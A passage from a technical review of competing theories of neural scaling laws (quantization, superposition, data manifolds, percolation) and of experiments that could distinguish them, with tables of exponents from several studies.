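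Michaud and colleagues distinguish quanta from tokens, since a model can predict the same token for different reasons. A comma might end a phrase such as "One day" or separate two items in a list. But dividing tokens into finer quanta does not necessarily raise α. For example, if each token divides into equally frequent quanta, and their number is proportional to the square root of the token's frequency, the quanta's frequencies still fall as 1/i. For α to reach 1.35, the frequencies of a single token's different uses must also fall steeply. That is plausible, but the gradient clusters are too imprecise to confirm it.

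### Storing facts with overlapping vectors

In the quantization theory, a network's capacity depends on its number of parameters, but the theory doesn't specify how the network arranges its quanta in the hidden state. An m × m matrix has m² parameters. If each fact takes a fixed number of them, the matrix must store far more facts than it has dimensions, so their vectors must overlap.

An associative memory returns a stored answer when given the matching input. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows that such a memory can store a number of facts proportional to its number of parameters, apart from logarithmic factors, when the inputs and answers are random unit vectors. Superposition is therefore compatible with the assumption that quanta take up parameters.

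Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, derived scaling laws for such a memory. Input i has a vector e_i, and answer y has a vector u_y. The memory is the matrix

M = Σ_i q_i e_i u_{f(i)}ᵀ

where f(i) is the correct answer for input i and q_i is the weight with which the memory stores that fact. For a given input, it returns the answer with the highest score e_iᵀMu_y. When inputs have frequencies proportional to 1/i^α, the error has the form

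ε ≈ 1/D^((α−1)/α) + 1/m^c

as *A Tale of Tails* (2024) summarizes the result. The first term is Hutter's law for facts the memory has never seen. The exponent c depends on the frequencies and on the storage weights. So although the vectors overlap, the loss does not follow a universal 1/m law.

In a rough calculation, the correct answer for input i scores about q_i. The other stored facts add random interference to every score, because their input vectors overlap with e_i by about 1/√m. The memory recalls fact i if q_i is clearly larger than this interference.

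- Suppose there are only a few possible answers, and the memory stores the K most frequent facts with equal weight. The interference is about √(K/m), so K can grow in proportion to m. The error is then proportional to 1/m^(α−1), as in weak superposition.
- If every fact has a different answer, the interference from the other facts is spread over many answers, and its bulk is only about √K/m. K can then grow almost as fast as m², and the error is roughly proportional to 1/m^(2(α−1)). Since the matrix has N = m² parameters, this is 1/N^(α−1), the law of the quantization theory.
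- If the weights are proportional to frequency and there are few answers, the common facts drown out the rare ones. The memory recalls only the facts up to a rank of about m^(1/(2α)), and the error is proportional to 1/m^((α−1)/(2α)).

For α = 1.5, the three exponents are 0.5, 1 and 0.17. In all three cases, the error is the total frequency of the facts that the memory cannot recall.

The contrast with strong superposition comes from how each model measures error. The associative memory has to choose the right answer, so interference adds no error until it changes the choice. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, the network has to reproduce the strength of every feature, and squared error penalizes even small deviations.

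With cross-entropy, the effect of interference depends on the text. When the text almost determines the next token, a large gap between scores keeps the loss negligible despite some interference. When several tokens are possible, the model has to get their probabilities right, and small errors in the scores raise the loss. Quanta stored in superposition could therefore produce either law. If the network stores every quantum and interference adds an error of c/m to each use, the total error is Σ p_i·c/m = c/m, whatever the frequencies. If some quanta remain unlearned, their total frequency adds a second term. With α = 1.35 and the shapes of the Chinchilla models, that term falls as 1/m^0.88, which is hard to distinguish from 1/m.

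*A Tale of Tails* uses the memory to study training on text that another model generated. Such text tends to lack rare items. If the training data contains no items beyond a certain rank, a learner cannot acquire those items, however large it is, and the scaling curve flattens. This follows directly when the loss is a sum over missing items.

### More neurons for the same skills

The quantization theory assumes that a larger network uses its extra capacity for new quanta. It could also use it to carry out the same skills more accurately. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, propose that the loss on a subtask is inversely proportional to the number of neurons the network devotes to it. They also suppose that every subtask keeps the same share of neurons as the network widens. If subtask i has a share r_i of k neurons and a weight w_i in the total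 loss, then

L ∝ Σ_i w_i/(r_i k) ∝ 1/k

The constant shares need not be a separate assumption, because they can follow from minimizing the total loss. If two subtasks have losses A/k₁ and B/k₂, where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of neurons assigned to them, the best division of a fixed number of neurons has k₁/k₂ = √(A/B), which does not depend on the total number.

To get a law for parameters, Song and colleagues assume that the number of neurons per subtask is proportional to the width m, and that depth also grows in proportion to m. The number of parameters N then grows as m³, and the loss falls as 1/N^(1/3), close to the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34. They warn that the match could be a coincidence.

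Their main experiment trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons to compute x², with penalties that pushed unneeded weights towards zero. As they increased the importance of accuracy relative to the penalties, more neurons became active and the error fell roughly as one over the number of active neurons. For most other functions they tried, the error fell faster at first and then followed a similar pattern, but sin²(πx) was an exception. When the network had to square two numbers separately, the ratio of neurons between the two tasks stayed constant.

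The mechanism behind the 1/k law in these networks remains unexplained. Superposition did not cause it, because each neuron was used for only one of the two tasks. Averaging did not cause it either, because that explanation requires different pairs of neurons to have independent errors. Song and colleagues matched neurons into pairs, each of which computed a rough version of x², and found that the errors of different pairs were in most cases almost perfectly correlated or anticorrelated.

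However, the network always had 1,000 neurons. Varying the importance of accuracy changed both the number of active neurons and the error, so the experiment does not show that extra neurons caused the improvement. The penalties may have set the exponent. In one dimension, the 4/d law would allow a ReLU network's squared error to fall as the inverse fourth power of its size.

The model also assumes that extra depth stops helping beyond some point. Song and colleagues therefore predict that widening language models at constant depth should lower the loss as 1/N^(1/2). The later fits to the Chinchilla runs gave a depth term almost as large as the width term, which counts against that.

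The 1/k law can also break down when there are many subtasks. If subtask frequencies are proportional to 1/i^α, the best allocation gives subtask i a share proportional to 1/i^(α/2). For α of 2 or less, the sum of these shares diverges over an infinite list, so a finite network has to leave out the rare subtasks. At α = 1.35, most of the loss then comes from the missing subtasks, and the loss again scales with the quantization exponent.

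### Quanta and manifolds from one model of data

Michaud and colleagues assume that skill frequencies follow a power law, without deriving it. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tries to explain where the power law comes from using percolation theory, which describes the clusters that form when neighbouring points on a grid are linked at random.

The points in Brill's grid are possible inputs. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same function can handle both, and p is the fraction of neighbouring pairs that are linked. Each cluster of linked points is one skill. Brill treats the links as random because the format of the input, such as pixels or token vectors, has no built-in relation to the structure of the world.

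The number of links determines which theory applies. When p is at or below a critical value, the data consist of many separate clusters, which Brill identifies with quanta. Above the critical value, one giant cluster dominates, and the data resemble a single manifold.

At the critical value, in a grid with six or more dimensions, each large cluster has an intrinsic dimension of 4. Brill calculates that cluster size falls with rank i as 1/i². Since larger clusters matter more often, this corresponds to α = 2.

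A network with capacity K must divide it among the clusters. Within each cluster, the loss falls as in the manifold theory, with an exponent of 4/d for ReLU networks. If the clusters are easy to learn, the loss depends on how many the network has learned, and the exponent is α − 1. If they are hard, the network uses its capacity on the largest few, and the exponent is 4/d. The overall exponent is therefore the smaller of the two. With α = 2 and d = 4, both are 1, which puts ReLU networks on the border between the theories. For the same α, the predicted exponent for data, (α − 1)/α, is 0.5.

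The value α = 2 depends on a questionable step. Brill ranks clusters by the probability that a random point lies in a cluster of at least a given size, which counts each cluster once for every point it contains. Counting each cluster only once gives sizes that fall with rank i as 1/i^(2/3), too slowly for the total frequency of unlearned clusters to follow a power law. The difference does not appear in the simulations because they grow each cluster from a random starting point, which also selects large clusters more often.

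In those simulations, Brill generated 316 clusters per dataset and predicted the value at each point from its nearest known neighbour. Over 50 random datasets, the losses matched the predicted curves well. But Brill told the predictor which cluster each point belonged to, and adjusted the number of training points separately for each cluster. The simulations therefore test the loss calculation but do not show whether neural networks divide their capacity in this way.

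The model does not require real data to be near the critical value, but Brill argues that people choose datasets that are worth learning. Data far below the critical value look random and a network can only memorize them, while data far above it have a giant cluster with so many dimensions that learning is extremely slow.

The comparison with language models depends on what counts as capacity. If capacity is the number of parameters, the predicted size exponent is 1, almost three times the Chinchilla value. If capacity is the width, which Brill estimates to grow as N^0.387 in the Chinchilla models, the size exponent is 0.387, close to the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.348. The loss would then be inversely proportional to width, as in strong superposition, even though here the loss comes from skills the network has not learned.

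## Which observations would separate the theories?

All three accounts can match the exponents measured on language models, so measuring the parameter-count exponent more precisely would do little to distinguish them. Their predictions differ more when researchers vary one factor at a time.

| | Strong superposition | Data manifold | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits the loss | Interference between overlapping feature vectors | Regions of the data surface that are too coarse | Skills the network has not learned |
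| Predicted exponent | 1 for width | At least 4/d for parameter count | α − 1 for parameter count |
| Does it change with the data? | Only if feature frequencies fall very steeply | Yes, through the intrinsic dimension d | Yes, through the frequency exponent α |
| Where scaling ends | When width reaches the number of features | No built-in end | When the network has learned every skill |

### Widening a network at fixed depth

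In the manifold and quantization theories, the loss depends on the number of parameters, regardless of their arrangement. Under strong superposition, part of the loss depends on width alone, and the combined law adds a depth term that extra width cannot reduce. If a researcher widens a network without adding layers, the combined law predicts that the loss will level off at the depth term, whereas a pure parameter law predicts that it will keep falling towards the irreducible loss.

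If data are plentiful and the network starts at the best shape, where the width term is twice the depth term, the combined law predicts that doubling the width k times at fixed depth multiplies the size-dependent loss by (2/3)/2^k + 1/3. The parameter count (without embeddings) grows as the square of the width m, so a parameter law with α_N = 0.34 predicts a factor of 2^(−0.68k).

| Doublings of width | Left on the combined law | Left on the parameter law | Difference in loss for a small network |
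|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

These numbers come from the two formulas, not from experiments. The last column assumes a network with 8 layers and a width of 512. The Chinchilla coefficients give this network a size-dependent loss of about 1.1.

One doubling barely separates the laws. A poorly chosen learning rate could produce a difference of 0.05, and at Chinchilla's scale the laws differ by only about 0.003. Three doublings of the small network, from about 25 million to 1.6 billion parameters, give a difference of 0.19, which is much easier to detect.

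However, fitting the floor freely can hide much of the difference. A curve of the form c/m plus a constant can match the first and last points of the parameter-law curve and miss the points between by at most 6% of the starting loss. Repeating the sweep at several depths would help, because under the combined law the floor should fall as 1/ℓ while the width coefficient stays the same.

A clean 1/m curve would not rule out every rival theory, because Brill's percolation model gives the same law if a network's capacity is its width.

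Fahim and Karim (2026) ran a small sweep of this kind in *The Depth Delusion*, training 16-layer transformers of four widths on 6.4 billion tokens each. The table compares the measured drops in loss with those predicted by the two laws, after scaling each law to match the first drop.

| Change in width | Measured drop | 1/m law | Parameter law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 to 512 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.494 |
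| 512 to 1,024 | 0.307 | 0.247 | 0.308 |
| 1,024 to 1,536 | 0.079 | 0.082 | 0.123 |

The parameter law matches the second drop and the 1/m law matches the third, but neither matches both. The widest model was trained on only about 10 tokens per parameter, compared with 166 for the narrowest, so it may have been undertrained. In that case, the last drop would be too small and its match with the 1/m law would be a coincidence. Fahim and Karim also used one random seed and the same peak learning rate at every width. The result also depends on how parameters are counted. If the count includes the embeddings, the parameter law predicts drops of 0.39 and 0.18, both well above the measured ones.

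Fahim and Karim's main claim concerns depth. At a width of 512, the loss rose from 3.435 with 16 layers to 3.468 with 24, then fell to 3.441 with 32. Under the combined law, extra layers cannot raise the loss. They attribute the rise to weak training signals in the early layers, which would make it a failure of training rather than a limit set by the model's shape. They used only one seed, so the rise could also be noise. They fitted a size exponent of 0.22, but its 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 0.65, so the fit cannot distinguish the theories.

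A sweep over more widths counts against the 1/m law. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers on web text with widths from 64 to 2,048. The average size exponent was 0.354, close to the Chinchilla value even though depth was fixed. Their parameter count includes the embeddings, which make up most of the parameters in narrow models. On the curve they fitted to all the runs, each doubling of width from 256 to 2,048 lowers the loss by about 80% as much as the previous one. Under a 1/m law, each drop would be half the previous one, whatever the loss floor.

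Two-layer networks may not behave like deep ones, and the narrowest may be below the critical width needed to represent every feature. The training method also affects the exponent. In other runs, Barkeshli and colleagues used maximal update parameterization, which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates so that networks of different widths learn features at similar rates. The exponent rose to about 0.50, but these runs also used shorter contexts and smaller batches. At that exponent, each drop would still be about 0.7 times the previous one.

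Sun and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's shape affects its loss beyond the effect of parameter count. They left out one parameter budget at a time and predicted its losses from the others. A formula based only on parameter count had a typical error of 0.084, compared with 0.072 for one with separable effects of depth and width. They caution that their fits do not identify separate losses from representation and processing. The combined law predicts that the best depth and width grow at the same rate, but two small studies reported departures from it in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues' best depth grew faster than their best width, while Fahim and Karim concluded the opposite.

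### Changing the data

Two accounts of scaling laws use the term "universality" differently. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the data determine the exponents, which many deep architectures share. Liu and Gore, in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that the exponents stay fixed when the data change. Training one architecture on different data would separate these claims.

Cagnetta and colleagues predict an exponent of γ/(2β) for dataset size, where β describes how token correlations weaken with distance and γ describes the benefit of longer contexts. They measured β directly by counting pairs of tokens.

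| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent | Data needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic short stories | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 42 times as much |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 136 times as much |

Liu and Gore quote the exponents predicted by Cagnetta and colleagues as 0.14 to 0.19. Liu and Gore's own exponent of 1/3 would require only eight times as much data to halve the reducible loss. Cagnetta and colleagues' predictions matched their training results within error when the fit used up to the first 10 of 12 points for the stories, or all 8 points for Wikipedia.

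The difference between the two predictions is only about 1.6 times its error, so these experiments are weak evidence that the exponent changes from one text collection to another. They are better evidence for an exponent below 1/3, but the treatment of the irreducible loss matters here as well. The rescaling that makes their loss curves coincide uses the total loss. On six Pythia models, Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the irreducible loss changed the fitted size exponent by nearly a factor of two. A similar effect on the data exponent could account for part of the gap between 0.19 and 1/3. The experiments also covered useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, far shorter than those of large language models.

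Liu and Gore suggest that both results may be right, but for different stages of training. Early in training, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, the softmax behaves almost linearly, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become sharply peaked and the one-third law applies. They note that the exponents from language statistics match early training, while later training follows a steeper curve.

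This explanation is plausible for a single training run but fits the experiments of Cagnetta and colleagues less well, because they designed their runs so that the amount of text, rather than training time, limited the loss. Also, if the loss contains one term proportional to 1/D^0.19 and another proportional to 1/D^(1/3), the term with the smaller exponent eventually dominates. For late training to follow the one-third law, the data-dependent term must be small over the range researchers have measured, or it must change its form.

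A researcher could test the two views more directly by repeating the same text for more training steps and measuring the loss on new text. Liu and Gore expect the extra steps to keep lowering this loss if the text is varied enough. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, a fixed amount of text limits how much context the model can learn to use, so the extra steps should eventually stop helping.

#### Power laws without power-law data

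Barkeshli and colleagues made a larger change to the data by generating it from random walks on a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links, in which every possible link was equally likely. Each step moves to a neighbouring node, with all neighbours equally likely, and the transformer has to predict the next node. Neither the frequencies of the nodes nor the probabilities of the steps follow a power law, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially.

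The loss still approximately followed a power law. A power law fit the loss with a mean squared error about seven times smaller than an exponential curve's for network size, and 24 times smaller for the amount of data. Barkeshli and colleagues then trained similar networks on more complex sequences. Some came from a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the one before it. Others came from small transformers trained on web text.

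For each measured size exponent α_N, the table also lists the data exponent that quantization would predict, α_N/(1 + α_N). In the simplest manifold theory, the data exponent would equal the size exponent.

| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent | Data exponent predicted by quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the graph | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Bigram text | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
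| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Web text, same training settings | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Web text, standard parameterization and longer contexts | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

The random-walk result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every scaling law comes from a power law in the data. If each link is a separate item to learn, the items are about equally common, and learning them one by one would not produce a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues also think the manifold theory does not apply, because sequences of discrete nodes have no obvious smooth surface. Strong superposition predicts a power law for evenly distributed features, so this result favours it.

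The exponents do not support the superposition explanation, which predicts a width exponent of 1. The size exponent for bigram text is about twice the one for web text, although the vocabulary and training settings were the same. Changing from parameter count to width would rescale both exponents in roughly the same way, so the width exponents must also differ by about a factor of two and cannot both be 1.

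Barkeshli and colleagues report that the size exponent falls steadily as the data become more complex. Most of this trend holds when the settings are matched, with the exponent falling from 0.98 for bigram text to 0.50 for text from a two-layer transformer. But web text also gives 0.50, and the exponent falls further, to 0.35, only when the parameterization, context length and batch size change too.

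Neither rival theory fits the whole table. The measured data exponent is above the quantization theory's prediction in every row. The manifold theory's prediction of equal exponents is roughly right for the three matched experiments on transformer-generated and web text, but it clearly fails for bigrams.

All three theories attribute the size term to limited capacity. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that optimization may cause it instead, because small models can often express a better solution than training finds. If so, choosing the best optimizer for each model size might remove the power law. They also found that they had to search carefully over training settings to get the random-graph results, and that the exponents depended on the range of sizes used in the fit.

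#### Would different exponents rule out a fixed one?

Scaling laws also describe vision tasks, and exponents for images, video or code may differ from those for text. Such a difference would count against a fixed exponent only if the fitting method, architecture and training settings matched. For text alone, size exponents range from 0.07 in an earlier study that left out the loss floor to 0.50 in the runs with maximal update parameterization, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between images and text could come from these choices alone.

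The same 1/m law for width can also give different exponents for parameter count if the image models in a comparison have a constant depth and the text models grow in both width and depth. A fair comparison would vary width and depth separately on each kind of data. It would also use well-trained models, because Liu and Gore expect fixed exponents only once the predictions are sharply peaked.

In the toy model, very skewed feature frequencies push the width exponent above 1. Liu and colleagues expect this could happen in specialized domains but not in ordinary language. A steeper width law for a narrow domain would therefore support their account, if researchers had measured the skew in advance. An exponent well below 1 in wide, well-trained networks would be harder to reconcile with it.

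Liu and colleagues already have some of the measurements for a modest version of this test. Fitting a separate width exponent to each of their four text collections would show whether the exponent differs between them. However, all four collections contain mostly ordinary text, and every estimate would come from the same models.

The data exponent varies even within the Chinchilla runs. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted it separately for each model size, they got values from about 0.3 to 0.6, apart from a few outliers. This casts doubt on formulas such as Chinchilla's, which add a size term and a data term with fixed exponents. The separate fits had a mean squared error about one-sixth that of the Chinchilla formula, but they also had many more adjustable numbers.

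### Changing the amount of superposition

Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition only in the toy model. Controlling it in language models would test their causal claim much more directly than any fitted exponent. They suggest that the nGPT architecture, and optimizers that keep training stable without weight decay, may work well partly because they encourage superposition.

The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* presents nGPT, the Nvidia design with fixed-length vectors, as an example of how denser packing can improve a model of the same size. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether nGPT's features overlap differently or whether that difference causes the improvement.

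Ordinary language models are already in strong superposition by the paper's own criterion, so giving the rows equal lengths would not move them out of the weak regime. This is one reason to doubt that the change would help, though it could still spread the vectors more evenly or help to represent features other than tokens.

nGPT could also improve training through the softmax. If a hidden state and a token vector both have length 1, their inner product lies between −1 and 1. With 50,000 tokens, a softmax over such scores could not give any token a probability above about 0.00015. To make confident predictions, a network of this kind needs a separate factor that multiplies the scores. An ordinary transformer can sharpen its predictions by lengthening many vectors, which is the slow process behind the one-third time law. Adjusting a separate factor might be faster, even if the overlaps stayed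 the same.

The evidence from weight decay has a similar weakness. In the toy model, less decay leads to more superposition, but an optimizer that makes decay unnecessary also changes how the network updates its weights. A fair test would keep the optimizer the same, vary only the decay on the feature vectors, and measure their overlaps.

#### Coefficients and exponents

Researchers have to compare several widths to tell whether a method changes the scaling exponent or the width coefficient c_m, because either change can improve performance at a single model size. If a method reduces c_m by 20%, the width term falls by 20% at every width. If it instead raises the exponent from 1 to 1.2, and networks with and without the method start with equal losses, widening both sixteenfold makes the width term 43% smaller with the method than without it.

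Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nGPT and training without weight decay may change only the coefficients. Liu and Gore give the optimizer Muon as another example, because it appears to speed up training by a constant factor compared with Adam while leaving the exponent similar.

A smaller coefficient can still save compute. Under the combined law, the compute needed to reach a given loss is proportional to c_m² when the designer chooses the best network shape and amount of data. Reducing c_m by 20% would save 36% of the compute. It would also make the best network about 20% narrower relative to its depth, which is a second prediction researchers can check.

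Reducing superposition would test the theory more severely than increasing it. The toy model predicts that if stronger weight decay made the head drop rare tokens, the loss would go from falling as 1/m to falling with the logarithm of the width m. The manifold and quantization theories do not predict this change. Strong weight decay could damage the network in other ways, so the experiment would have to check that the dropped tokens account for the increase in loss.

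Liu and colleagues warn that encouraging superposition may make networks harder to interpret and complicate AI safety research. Theory reviewed by Shi and colleagues indicates how hard it can be to recover the features. A single linear map can recover every combination of active features only if the width grows almost as fast as the square of the number active at once. More elaborate methods that search for sparse explanations can work with a width that grows only linearly with that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

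These methods do not establish which features a trained network uses. Shi and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a larger set of candidate features. On several common tests, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones. Researchers could therefore get a good score without finding the network's own features. Liu and colleagues write that two models with the same pretraining loss but different amounts of superposition may differ in reasoning or in how well they respond to reinforcement learning, so comparing loss alone may miss some of the harms or benefits of changing superposition.

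### Looking for the end of the power law

Liu and colleagues expect the width-dependent loss to leave the power law and vanish as the width approaches the number of features, n. The lower bound on squared overlaps suggests how this would happen. It makes the interference proportional to

(n − m)/m

For large n, this is smaller than a pure 1/m law by a fraction m/n. The difference is 10% at a tenth of the final width and 50% at half the final width.

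If tokens are the features, then n, the number of features, is the vocabulary size. The Decoder's article presents the vocabulary size as the point where the power law breaks down, whereas Liu and colleagues treat it as a possible lower bound on n.

Byte-level models show why the vocabulary cannot be the general limit. Their vocabulary has only 256 entries, but the language they must learn is no simpler. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the best model with 50 million parameters had 40 layers, which implies a width of about 320 under the usual formula for parameter count. That width is already above the vocabulary size, and the preferred width was still growing with the parameter budget. If bytes were the only features, extra width should have stopped reducing interference by then.

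In a table, Fahim and Karim compare the widths of three large language models released between 2020 and 2024 with the GPT-2 tokenizer's vocabulary of 50,257 and a hypothetical million features.

| Model | Width | Share of 50,257 tokens | Share of one million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 8,192 | 16% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3 175B | 12,288 | 24% | 1.2% |
| PaLM 540B | 18,432 | 37% | 1.8% |

Under the combined law, the best width grows as compute to the power 1/6. Reaching even the smaller limit by ordinary scaling, which means increasing the width from 12,288 to 50,257, would therefore take about 4,700 times as much compute. A very wide, shallow network could reach the limit with less compute, but the depth term would then make up much of its loss.

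The departure from the power law would also be hard to see in a large model. With the Chinchilla coefficient, the pure 1/m law predicts a width term of only about 0.031 at 12,288 dimensions. If n were 50,257, the term would be about 0.008 smaller, and errors in the depth, data or irreducible term could easily hide that difference.

Small artificial tasks make a better test because the experimenter knows what the network has to represent. One graph that Barkeshli and colleagues used had about 1,000 nodes and 5,000 links. If nodes are the features, the width-dependent loss should vanish at about 1,000 dimensions, but if the network represents each link separately, the loss could keep falling up to about 5,000. Measuring the vectors as well as the loss would help show which count matters.

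Quantization also allows scaling to end, because a finite list of skills runs out. Its loss curve would also bend downwards near the end, so the bend alone would not identify superposition. To separate the theories, a researcher could compare a wide, shallow network with a narrow, deep one that has the same number of parameters. Under strong superposition, the wide network's interference should disappear first. If the number of parameters determines how many skills a network can store, the two networks should run out of skills to learn at about the same size.
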